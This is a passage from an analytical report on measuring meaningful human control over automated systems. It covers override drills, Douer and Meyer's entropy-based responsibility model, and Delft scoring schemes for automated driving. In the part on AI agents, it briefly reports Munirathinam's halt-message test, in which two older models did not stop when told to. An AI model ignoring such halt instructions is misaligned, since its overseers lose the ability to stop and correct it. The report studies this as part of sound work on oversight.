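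Other people can change a result later. Aged Care Guide reports that reviews affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Of the 224 requests that led to a ruling on the decision itself, 59% changed it. People are more likely to challenge results that look wrong, so this is not the tool's error rate. Someone had the power to correct these decisions, but applicants had to ask for a correction after the assessment was over.

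The department has an argument for limiting overrides. It told the Ombudsman that funding is limited, and it described standardisation as a way to allocate support consistently and fairly. If assessors could raise anyone's priority, people with the same needs might get different support depending on who assessed them. Overrides can also be mistaken, as most were in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment. A higher authority score is therefore not always better, especially if operators can't tell wrong outputs from right ones.

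However, a system can allow some overrides and still be consistent. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The algorithm would still determine the result in ordinary cases. The department pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases, and the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. In November 2026, a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). These proposals give the assessor different amounts of authority. An override lets the assessor change the result, while escalation only lets them start a process that somebody else decides, and the person may go without support in the meantime.

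National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Among nurses whose employers used scores to predict patients' outcomes or risks, 40% said they couldn't modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images or sounds to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they couldn't change the software's assessments. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes an earlier survey in which the union asked 1,042 nurses whether AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. About a quarter said yes. Of those, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm and 31% said they were not.

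We probably can't use these surveys to estimate how common the problem is nationally, because the union campaigns on the issue and surveyed its own members. The surveys also recorded what nurses believed they could do, and nobody tested whether their overrides worked. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a qualified professional beside a machine has the power to correct it.

Nurses at UC Davis Medical Center need a doctor's approval to question the results of a program that predicts sepsis, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024). This may be a sensible safeguard if a doctor is always available within minutes. But if the nearest doctor is busy for an hour, the nurse has little authority over an urgent case, even though the hospital as a whole has plenty.

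An operator may have a working override but avoid using it for fear of the consequences. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026) describes a nurse who wanted to comfort a caller but held back, fearing a lower monthly performance score and a reprimand. The same pressure could stop an operator from rejecting an algorithm's output, and it wouldn't appear in a list of the operator's permissions. However, departing from a script isn't quite the same as overriding an algorithm, and one nurse's fear doesn't establish that managers punish anyone.

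### An override drill

A drill can show how much of an operator's formal authority is effective:

1. Testers create realistic cases with fictitious people or records, in which the system's output is clearly wrong.
2. They tell the operator about the error and ask them to correct it by the usual route. Supervisors and other departments don't know that it is a drill.
3. Testers check the system where the decision has its effect, such as the payment system, to see whether the correction arrived before the harm would have occurred.
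4. They check again after a week to see whether anyone has reversed it.

The operator already knows about the error, so the drill measures authority separately from understanding. The drill should be kept secret from supervisors, who might otherwise approve the request faster than usual.

The score is the share of attempted overrides that take effect in time and last. Suppose operators in a benefits office make 40 attempts.

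| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The rules or the software blocked the override | 4 |
| A supervisor approved it too late | 6 |
| The screen showed the change, but the payment system kept the old decision | 3 |
| It took effect, but another department reversed it | 5 |
| It took effect and lasted | 22 |

The office's rules and software allowed an override in 36 of the 40 cases (90%), but only 22 of the 40 attempts (55%) were effective. Faster approval might fix six of the failed overrides, while the three that never reached the payment system need a software repair. With 40 attempts, the true rate of effective overrides could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%, so the office would need a larger drill to detect a modest improvement.

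Testers have to count blocked override attempts as failures. If they counted only the overrides that the software accepted, a system with no override would have no attempts and therefore no failures. Testers should also report results separately for each kind of override and each operator. Otherwise, a perfect record for correcting addresses could hide the fact that nobody can stop a payment, and combined results could hide large differences between a manager and a trainee who have the same button.

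In ordinary work, a second reviewer may be right to reverse an operator's override and restore the system's decision, so a reversal is not always a failure of authority. In the drill, the testers know that the override was correct, so a reversal means that the operator could not keep the right decision in place.

For AI agents, the drill should cover more than the stop button. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Testers can ask the operator to withdraw a permission of each kind and check whether the agent can still use it. An operator who can cancel one email but can't revoke the agent's access to the mail server may have to cancel the next email too. Munirathinam's halt messages amounted to a small drill for stopping, in which the two older models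 had an effective override rate of zero.

The success rate in a drill measures how often operators manage to override a system when told to. How often they override it in ordinary work also depends on how often they disagree with it and whether they dare to act. Operators in a drill have little reason to fear a reprimand, because they are following instructions. To find out whether fear or inconvenience stops operators from overriding a system, an organisation can ask reviewers after a seeded-fault test which errors they noticed but left alone, and why. It can also check whether people who override the system have to write longer justifications, miss their targets or get lower performance scores, even when they were right.

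## The human's share in the outcome, measured in bits

Operators who can override a system may still make little difference to what happens. An organisation can work out how much difference they make by recording what the system recommended and what the operator then did. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for the human's causal responsibility, which is the share of an outcome that the human's own contribution accounts for, as distinct from blame. The score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory.

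### Entropy

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before we find out, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. If $X$ takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

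Conditional entropy, $H(X|Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once we know $Y$. If $X$ is whether it rains tomorrow and $Y$ is the forecast, $H(X|Y)$ is zero for a perfect forecast and equal to $H(X)$ for a useless one.

### The Responsibility Quantification model

Let $Z$ be the outcome and $Y$ everything the automation contributes, including its measurements and its recommendation. Douer and Meyer define the human's causal responsibility as

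$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z|Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The human's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the automation's contribution, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. If the automation fully determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the outcome does not depend on the automation, the share is 1.

When the human has the final word, the outcome is simply the human's choice, $X$. The share is then $H(X|Y)/H(X)$, which equals $[H(X,Y) - H(Y)]/H(X)$, where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the choice and the recommendation together. (Some later papers on the model misprint the $H(Y)$ as $H(X)$.)

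Suppose a system recommends "approve" in half of cases and "reject" in the other half, and a reviewer departs from each recommendation equally often. The reviewer's decisions are then evenly split, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit, and the human's share in the outcome depends only on how often the reviewer departs from the system.

| Cases in which the reviewer departs from the system | Human's share |
|---|---|
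| None | 0 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50%, at random | 1 |
| All | 0 |

A reviewer who always does the opposite of what the system recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision. A reviewer who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. The figure therefore measures influence, meaning how much the outcomes vary for reasons other than the automation, and not the quality of the reviewer's judgement. If the system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors and changes nothing else raises the accuracy to 95%. A reviewer who instead overturns the same number of correct recommendations lowers it to 85%. Both depart from the system in 5% of cases, and both score 0.29 if they do so at the same rate whichever option the system recommends.

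The human's share also depends on how often the system gives each recommendation. If it recommends rejection in only 10% of cases, and the reviewer still departs from each recommendation 5% of the time, the share rises from 0.29 to 0.49. It rises because the outcomes are less uncertain overall, so the same departures make up a larger part of the uncertainty, even though the reviewer is no more independent. Two departments' shares are comparable only if their systems make recommendations in similar proportions.

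The model is based on the assumption that the human and the system behave stably and that a long enough record represents their behaviour. Learning, fatigue or a software update can break this assumption. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles. The model also leaves out time, so a reviewer with three seconds per case has the same share as one with twenty minutes if their decisions have the same statistical relationship to the system's recommendations.

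### A weapon whose operator has the last word

To see what the model implies for weapons, Douer and Meyer imagined a system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. The operator sees this classification, makes an independent observation and decides whether to engage. They used no data from real weapons and assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows the system's accuracy, and combines the two sources of information optimally.

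The operator and the system each have a sensitivity $d'$, which is their ability to tell targets from other objects. In the main example, 20% of objects are targets, and the operator and the system agree about how bad each kind of error is.

| System's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
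| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

This operator decides every engagement and can override every classification, yet may account for less than a fifth of the outcome, because a rational operator usually defers to a system that is much better at the task. A human can therefore have major functions and full authority but only a small share in the outcome.

The human's share is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it. The operator has the same information and makes the same choice in both cases, and only whether engaging or aborting requires an action differs. This holds only because the model ignores time. If an operator has half a second to act, the weapon's default behavior matters a great deal.

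The operator's share is higher when the operator and the system's designers disagree about how serious each type of error is. If the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% when the operator and the system use similar thresholds, but 40–50% when one threshold is more than ten times the other. For example, an operator who worries much more than the designers did about hitting a civilian has good reason to overrule a more accurate machine.

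Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They argue that as systems improve, society will have to choose between letting them run alone and limiting their use. Keeping a human beside such a system may satisfy a regulation without affecting the results. They make an exception for people who contribute something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information.

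### What students did in the laboratory

Real people are not perfectly rational, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people do. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. They saw one rectangle at a time and decided whether to accept it as an intact item or reject it as a defective one. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. Forty percent of the items were defective, and students lost twice as many points for accepting a defective item as for rejecting an intact one.

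For half of the students, the lengths overlapped heavily, which gave them a sensitivity of 1. For the others, a smaller overlap gave a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student made 100 decisions with a weak system (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a strong one (2.3). The first 50 with each system were mainly for practice.

In a second experiment, 30 other students all had a sensitivity of 1 and used two strong systems. One had the threshold that suited the students' own payoffs. The other showed a red light on much weaker evidence, so it missed almost no defective items but flagged 65% of intact ones.

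The theoretical share is what a perfectly rational person would have had. The measured share applies the same formula to the students' actual decisions. Students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
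| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, matching threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, much lower threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The gaps were largest when weak students used a strong system with a matching threshold. A rational student would have departed from that system in about 1.6% of cases, but the thresholds that students used in the second experiment imply that they departed from it in about 10%. In the first experiment, the student and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with the 2.3 a student would have achieved by simply copying the light. These students had nearly four times the model's optimal share in the outcome, and the excess made their decisions worse.

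As predicted, weak students relied far less on the strong system when it used a much lower threshold (last row), even though its underlying ability was the same. Only 51% of the items with a red light were defective, so the students had to use their own judgement. But they also distrusted the green light, which was right 99% of the time.

Across the six conditions, the theoretical and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that the model can predict behaviour. But a correlation only shows that the two figures rise and fall together, and it can be high even if one is consistently too low. The model ranked the conditions well but was wrong by 34 and 31 percentage points when a weak student used a strong system with a matching threshold. The warning that people will contribute little to advanced systems is based on that same situation, yet the students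 did contribute, mostly by interfering.

The students' own ratings followed the measured shares closely. A statistical analysis suggested that these ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Most participants were engineering undergraduates, and they found out after every decision whether they were right. Reviewers at work rarely get such quick feedback, so they may judge their own influence less accurately.

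### Blame in a cheese factory

Douer and Meyer's *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* compared how operators and observers judge the operator's share of the responsibility. Participants worked in pairs, with one, the "actor", making decisions with an automated aid while the other observed. Actors and observers gave similar ratings of the actor's share, and of how capable the system and the actor were.

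Opinions differed much more in a real workplace. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk, and flushing it would ruin the milk.

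About one alert in 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. They could also climb a ladder and look, which delays production by 15 minutes.

| Mistake | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Flushing a container that still holds milk | 5,040 shekels |
| Checking a container that is empty | 750 shekels |

Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the container is empty 99.8% of the time. Flushing it has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking it. The best policy is to obey every alert, so the alert completely determines the action and the operator's theoretical share is zero.

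Douer and colleagues asked five people at the dairy to judge three fictional incidents. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and destroyed 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought this was mostly the right action and assigned the fictional operator little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the fictional operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar ratings. The second incident involved a smaller loss and a more plausible alert, and the supervisor, the quality manager and the financial officer judged it more leniently. In the third, the operator suspected a false alert and checked the container, which was empty. Most of the five approved of this, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay.

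Douer and colleagues compare these judgements to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They call the answers anecdotal because only one person represented each job.

The supervisor in the first incident may also have been right, since he or she had filled the container half an hour earlier and a full container lasts about four hours. The operator could have called to ask, which would have been much easier than climbing the ladder. To justify the climb, an operator needs evidence that is roughly 600 times as likely if the container holds milk as if it is empty. An ordinary memory that is right 90% of the time is only 9 times as likely, but knowing that somebody has just filled the container might be enough. The theoretical share of zero describes the best policy for ordinary alerts, so it doesn't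 settle whether the operator should have obeyed this one.

### Scoring a single past decision

Entropy describes a pattern across many cases, so it can't measure anyone's share in one accident. An older approach, which Douer and Meyer describe, measures how close a person's action came to deciding the outcome. The person's score is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly in other people's actions, that would have made the person's action decisive. If a committee of three approves a loan by two votes to one, either supporter could have blocked it, so each scores 1. If the vote is unanimous, another member would first have to switch sides, so each member scores 1/2. This works for votes, but it leaves out probabilities and is less suited to cases where people and machines depend on each other's information.

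*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes three measures for past events. The first is for repeated tasks and applies the original formula to the record of past cases. The other two are for a single event in which the human chose the action. One measures how much of the information behind the decision came from the human, and the other how reasonable the action was.

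In their worked example, a system classifies objects as signals or noise, and 20% of the objects are signals. The system reports a signal, but the human's own observation points strongly to noise.

| Information used | Probability of a signal |
|---|---|
| System only | 72% |
| Human's observation only | 1% |
| Both, in the best combination | 8% |

The human's share of the information depends on how close the combined estimate is to the human's estimate and to the system's. Douer and Meyer measure this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. In this case, the combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's and 0.16 from the human's, so the human's share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%, even though the human had a lower sensitivity than the system.

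Suppose the human then rejects the object as noise, and it turns out to be a signal. A correct decision earns 10 points, a false acceptance loses 10 and a missed signal loses 20. With an 8% chance of a signal, rejecting has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting −8.4. Reasonableness is $e^{U - U^*}$, where $U$ is the expected value of the chosen action and $U^*$ is that of the best one. Rejecting the object scores 1, the highest possible value, even though it lost 20 points. Accepting it would have scored almost 0.

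The two measures separate bad luck from bad judgement, which managers at the dairy arguably failed to do. But the second measure's scores depend on the unit used for payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs by ten leaves the decision unchanged but raises the score for accepting the object from almost 0 to 0.20. An investigator who counts losses in thousands of dollars would therefore give a poor decision a higher score than one who counts in dollars. The best action scores 1 in any unit, so the measure reliably identifies the best choice, but scores below 1 mean little without an agreed unit.

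Both measures also require facts that investigators may struggle to establish. The 2023 paper discusses the bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. Its chief executive and the two heads of its equities business resigned. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating whether it was reasonable to ignore the warning, but they did not attempt it. The calculation would require knowing how often such warnings were false and how well employees could detect fraud without them.

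### Decisions that unfold over time

The original model assumes that circumstances don't change. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, used "causation strength" to estimate how much automation influences a person making a decision while circumstances change. They applied their model to a choice between two categories.

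The automation needed high sensitivity to have much influence, but that was not enough. People whose own sensitivity was high were unlikely to change their minds, however good the automation was.

Saad and Meyer also found that the human's share can change sharply when the human's ability declines, for example through fatigue. They call this a "Responsibility Cliff". The laboratory predictions come from the older model, but they give a rough idea of how large this change could be. With a strong system, a person with a sensitivity of 2.3 has a theoretical share of 47%, while a person with a sensitivity of 1 has only 12%. If tiredness during a night shift reduced someone's sensitivity from 2.3 to 1, their share should fall by about three-quarters, even though their job and powers stayed the same.

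Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, ask how a sequence of events would have turned out if one participant had taken a different action. They then attribute parts of the difference in outcome to the other participants' responses and to changes in the environment. This method could suit a single accident in which a person's early mistake did harm only because several software agents reacted to it. The entropy formula would require data from many similar accidents to produce a figure.

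### Rightly agreeing with a good system

A low share can be a sign of good judgement. Suppose a doctor examines every scan carefully before looking at an AI system's diagnosis. The system happens to be right every time, and the doctor always agrees. The doctor's share is zero, as it would be for a colleague who signs every diagnosis without opening the scan. The two differ in what they would have done if the system had been wrong, and a record without errors can't show this. Seeded faults can reveal the difference because they create cases in which the careful doctor would disagree.

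Douer and Meyer give a partial answer by distinguishing causal responsibility from role responsibility, which concerns a person's duties, and from legal and moral responsibility, which concern liability and blame. The dairy operator had a duty to respond to alerts but a theoretical causal share of zero. Douer and Meyer worry that organisations will blame people like this operator for outcomes they barely influenced, and hope the measure will help prevent this.

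The distinction explains why a causal share of zero is not a criticism of the careful doctor. The careless doctor also has a share of zero, but got it by neglecting a duty, so the share is no excuse. If investigators treated a low share as a defence, the less someone checked, the stronger their defence would be.

Comparing the measured share with the theoretical one helps tell these cases apart. If a rational person with the same information would have had a share of 47% and the reviewer's share is zero, the reviewer is probably ignoring useful evidence. If both are zero, as in the dairy's ordinary routine, the reviewer has nothing useful to add, and the organisation should give them better information or stop presenting them as a safeguard. If the measured share is much higher than the theoretical one, as it was for the weak students with a strong system, the reviewer is probably interfering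 too much. A higher share is therefore not always better, and a reviewer could raise it by overriding at random. The comparison requires good estimates of how accurate the person and the system are on their own.

A deeper disagreement is over whether meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons, which it can do even when nobody intervenes. If a drone always did what its commander had good reason to want, the commander would never need to overrule it. The entropy formula would then give the commander a share of zero, even though the drone followed the commander's reasons perfectly.

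## Scoring whether a system follows human reasons and whether someone can answer for it

To give credit for control that works without anybody intervening, a measure has to directly score tracking, which is how well the system follows human reasons. It also has to score tracing, which is whether somebody understood the system and their own responsibility. Most attempts to score them come from philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology, who ran a joint project on automated driving from 2017 to 2021.

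In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring the group's results together. They accept that notions such as responsibility will always be partly qualitative, but try to get as close as they can to something measurable.

### The evaluation cascade

The group's score for tracing is the "evaluation cascade", which they credit to Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*. An assessor lists everyone who might control the vehicle and rates them on a six-point scale, from 0 to 5, for four aspects:

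- **A:** exerting operational control, such as steering and braking;
- **B:** the involvement of a human;
- **C:** the ability to understand and use the system;
- **D:** the ability to understand their own moral responsibility for what it does.

For each aspect, the assessor keeps the highest rating that anybody received. The cascade then compares this rating with the score carried over from the previous aspect and keeps the lower of the two. If $x_{i,k}$ is person $i$'s rating on aspect $k$, the score after that aspect is

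$$s_k = \min\left(s_{k-1},\ \max_i x_{i,k}\right)$$

and the score after aspect D is the final result.

The group tried this on a car that a human and an automated system take turns driving.

| Aspect | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A. Operational control | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 |
| C. Understanding the system | 2 |
| D. Understanding one's own responsibility | 2 |
| **Final score** | **2** |

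The average would be 3.25, but under the cascade's rule a strong aspect can't make up for a weak one. The car is plainly under someone's operational control, and the low result comes from people's limited understanding of it.

The score can only stay level or fall down the cascade, so the final score would still be 2 if the original rating for responsibility had been 4. An organisation that wants to know what to fix therefore needs the original ratings as well. If both original ratings are 2, better training in how the car works would not raise the final score until somebody also understood their responsibility.

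Eleven Dutch driving examiners gave the Delft researchers a possible explanation for the low ratings. They said nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance features in the cars they buy. Some doubted that people can learn to supervise such features at all.

The ratings are less reliable than the arithmetic applied to them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the ratings as subjective and give one set of scores, with no estimate of how closely independent assessors would agree. Agreement is fairly easy to measure, but some of it will be due to chance. Suppose two assessors rate drivers' understanding of 50 different cars, and each gives a 2 to 80% of the cars and a 3 to the rest. If they assigned these ratings at random, they would still be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the cars. If they actually agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa, a measure of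 agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, so the 80% figure alone would make the ratings look much more consistent than they are.

Forecasting tests and seeded faults could replace some of the guesswork about aspect C. Aspect D is harder to score because people can recite their responsibilities without taking them seriously.

### What each driving level demands of a novice

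A rating of 2 for understanding doesn't specify what the driver fails to understand. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) go into more detail by counting the demands each SAE level places on someone who has just passed a European driving test. They sort these demands into three kinds, following the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention, rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through an unfamiliar situation.

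The 128 skills for manual driving come from a European working group on driving tests, and the 254 rules come from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. No standard list of knowledge-based behaviours existed, so Heikoop and colleagues compiled 65 from documents about advanced driving courses. They then worked out what each level of automation would add or remove, partly by reviewing the assistance systems on the market and partly by inference.

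| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 |
| Rules | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 |
| Knowledge-based behaviours | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 |

The total hardly changes from level 0 to level 2 (447 and 445), but its make-up does. The car takes over 14 skill-based and 4 rule-based behaviours, mostly things that drivers already do well, such as keeping a steady distance. The driver takes on 16 more knowledge-based behaviours, such as understanding how the driver and the system divide the work and knowing when it is safe to do something else.

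The low figures for level 3 are deceptive. A level 3 car can drive itself almost anywhere, but the driver must still take over when the car signals, and may then need everything on the level 0 list after hours or months without practice. Heikoop and colleagues call this expectation of the driver misplaced. Their figures for levels 4 and 5 are largely speculative, because no such cars were on sale to consumers when they wrote.

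Counts like these are useful as a checklist. A driving school could compare the 81 behaviours with its syllabus to find the ones it doesn't teach. But the counts are a poor scale, because checking the tyre pressure counts as much as an emergency stop, and splitting one traffic rule into three would raise the total by two. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight the items or test the framework on drivers. The counts also describe what driving the car requires rather than the driver's ability, so two drivers of the same car get the same figures even if one has mastered all 81 behaviours and the other none. Testing drivers on each item would bring the counts much closer to a measure of control.

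Heikoop and colleagues conclude that at higher levels of automation, designers or control-room operators may be better candidates than drivers to satisfy the tracing condition. The assessor would then have to rate people outside the car.

### Control spread over several people

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) draws on work about weapons, cars and healthcare to map who these people might be, arranging them by their distance from the machine.

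| Distance | Who | How they exert control |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | User, remote supervisor | Operating the system or stepping in |
| Further away | Designers, manufacturers, trainers | Design, software updates, training |
| Furthest | Government, regulators, society | Laws, standards, public pressure |

Control can improve in two ways under this framework. Users learn from experience, and so may the machine, which Calvert calls "implicit proximal updating". People further away can also make deliberate changes, such as issuing a software update or requiring more training ("explicit distal updating"). Other principles include involving many stakeholders in the design and building in redundancy, such as a remote supervisor who can take over if the user fails.

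The framework doesn't include a numerical measure. It is useful to anyone who wants to build one, because it provides a list of people to rate and a reason to repeat the ratings after an update. Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for weapons, discussed earlier, for covering only the operator.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show why the wider view matters. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) recounts how faulty sensors fed data to a new automatic control system that the pilots didn't understand or even know was installed. Rating only the pilots would show that they didn't understand the system, but not that decisions about design and testing were the reason.

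Rating more people creates a problem for the evaluation cascade, however. The cascade takes the highest rating separately for each aspect, so the ratings may come from different people. In the earlier drone example, only the programmers know that the child detector fails at dusk, and only the commander feels responsible for the flight. Their ratings might look like this:

| | Understands the system | Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
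|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If operational control and human involvement also score 5, the cascade gives the drone a perfect 5. Yet tracing fails, because it requires one person who has both kinds of understanding. The remedy is to reverse the order of the last two steps. The assessor first takes the lower rating for each person and then looks for the best person:

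$$\max_i \min\left(x_{i,C},\ x_{i,D}\right) = 1$$

Effective teamwork still counts in this version. If the programmers brief the commander about dusk, the commander's own understanding improves, which raises the score.

A car can correctly receive a high tracing score even if nobody can prevent a collision in the next ten seconds. Its designer may understand it perfectly and accept full responsibility for it, but be able to act only through an update that takes weeks. Assessors should therefore state how quickly the person behind the score can act.

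### Near and distant reasons

Tracking is harder to score than tracing, because somebody first has to decide which reasons the system should follow. The Delft group arranges reasons on a "proximity scale", from those closest to the system's behaviour to the most distant. When a car steers right, the closest reason might be the driver's intention to turn the wheel that way, followed by the plan to leave the motorway, the plan to get home, and the hope of sleeping well and doing a good job the next day. Society's values and norms are at the distant end of the scale.

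*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) quotes a simple rule that the scale's inventors suggest for conflicts between reasons. The system should follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her wish conflicts with the more distant reason of safety, so the car takes back control.

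The rule works for Lucy because the more distant reason is also the more important one. But if a passenger wants to stop for the toilet and also plans to reach work on time, the rule makes the car drive on, because getting to work is the more distant reason. Distance indicates how directly a reason bears on a manoeuvre, which is different from how much the reason matters.

A ranking of reasons also doesn't show how much one outweighs another. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, went further and built what they describe as a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control for traffic. They broke the driver, vehicle and traffic environment into components and described some of the links between them mathematically. In their demonstration, an automated car on a city street gradually learns to overtake a cyclist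 while balancing two human reasons, traffic safety and arriving on time.

Calvert and Mecacci think the demonstration shows that their approach is valid. It does show that a car can optimise for reasons once they are expressed as numbers, but it is weaker evidence that the numbers capture what people care about. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that many of the links required assumptions, and that some, such as the effect of society's values on how much risk is acceptable, had to be left without equations for now.

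### Scoring the ways past a cyclist

Suryana's (2026) Delft doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, examines where the numbers should come from. Interviews with experts on automated vehicles showed that several reasons usually apply at once and that their importance depends on the context, so Suryana doesn't treat reasons as fixed values. Software added alongside the car's ordinary planning system evaluates the paths the car could take, so manufacturers would not have to design a new controller.

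The software scores each possible path against each person's reasons. It combines the scores for each person and then across people, and applies a "balance function" between the people before it selects a path.

An invented example shows how much depends on the last stages. A car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. It can stay behind, pass with plenty of room by crossing the line, or squeeze past within its lane. Each path gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it serves three parties.

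| Path | Passenger (arrive on time) | Cyclist (feel safe) | Road authority (respect the line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Pass wide | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Squeeze past | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One way to combine these is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i - \lambda\,(s_{\max} - s_{\min})$$

where $s_i$ is the score for party $i$ and $w_i$ is that party's weight. The last term is a simple balance function, which penalises paths that serve one party much better than another. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 switches it off.

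| Path | Equal weights, λ = 0 | Authority counts double, λ = 0 | Authority counts double, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.63 | 0.73 | **0.33** |
| Pass wide | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Squeeze past | 0.67 | **0.75** | 0.30 |

Each path wins under one set of weights, although the car, the road and the people's reasons don't change. The car squeezes past the cyclist when the road authority is given more weight, even though that sounds like the cautious choice. So a manoeuvre's score of 0.75 for human reasons means little unless it is reported with the weights and the name of whoever chose them.

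A high score for a path also does not establish tracking, which requires the car's behaviour to change when the reasons change. A car that never overtakes would score well on narrow roads without responding to reasons. Testers could test for tracking with pairs of simulated scenes. In 50 pairs, they change something that should alter the manoeuvre, such as adding an oncoming van. In another 50, they change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket. If the car alters its manoeuvre in 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, its rates are 80% and 10%, and the formula for reviewers' sensitivity gives a $d'$ of about 2.1. The car that never overtakes would have the same rate in both groups, so it would show no sensitivity.

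Suryana also studied whether researchers can detect control in real use. Users of partially automated cars described how their sense of safety, trust and responsibility changed as they drove. In simulator experiments, data on driving behaviour captured some aspects of tracking during specific events, such as a conflict between the driver and the automation. Behaviour alone did not reveal tracing, since a person's steering doesn't show whether they understand their responsibility. Measuring both tracking and tracing therefore requires asking people as well as recording what they do. In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear that a system is "fully under meaningful human control".

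### What people want and what they have reason to do

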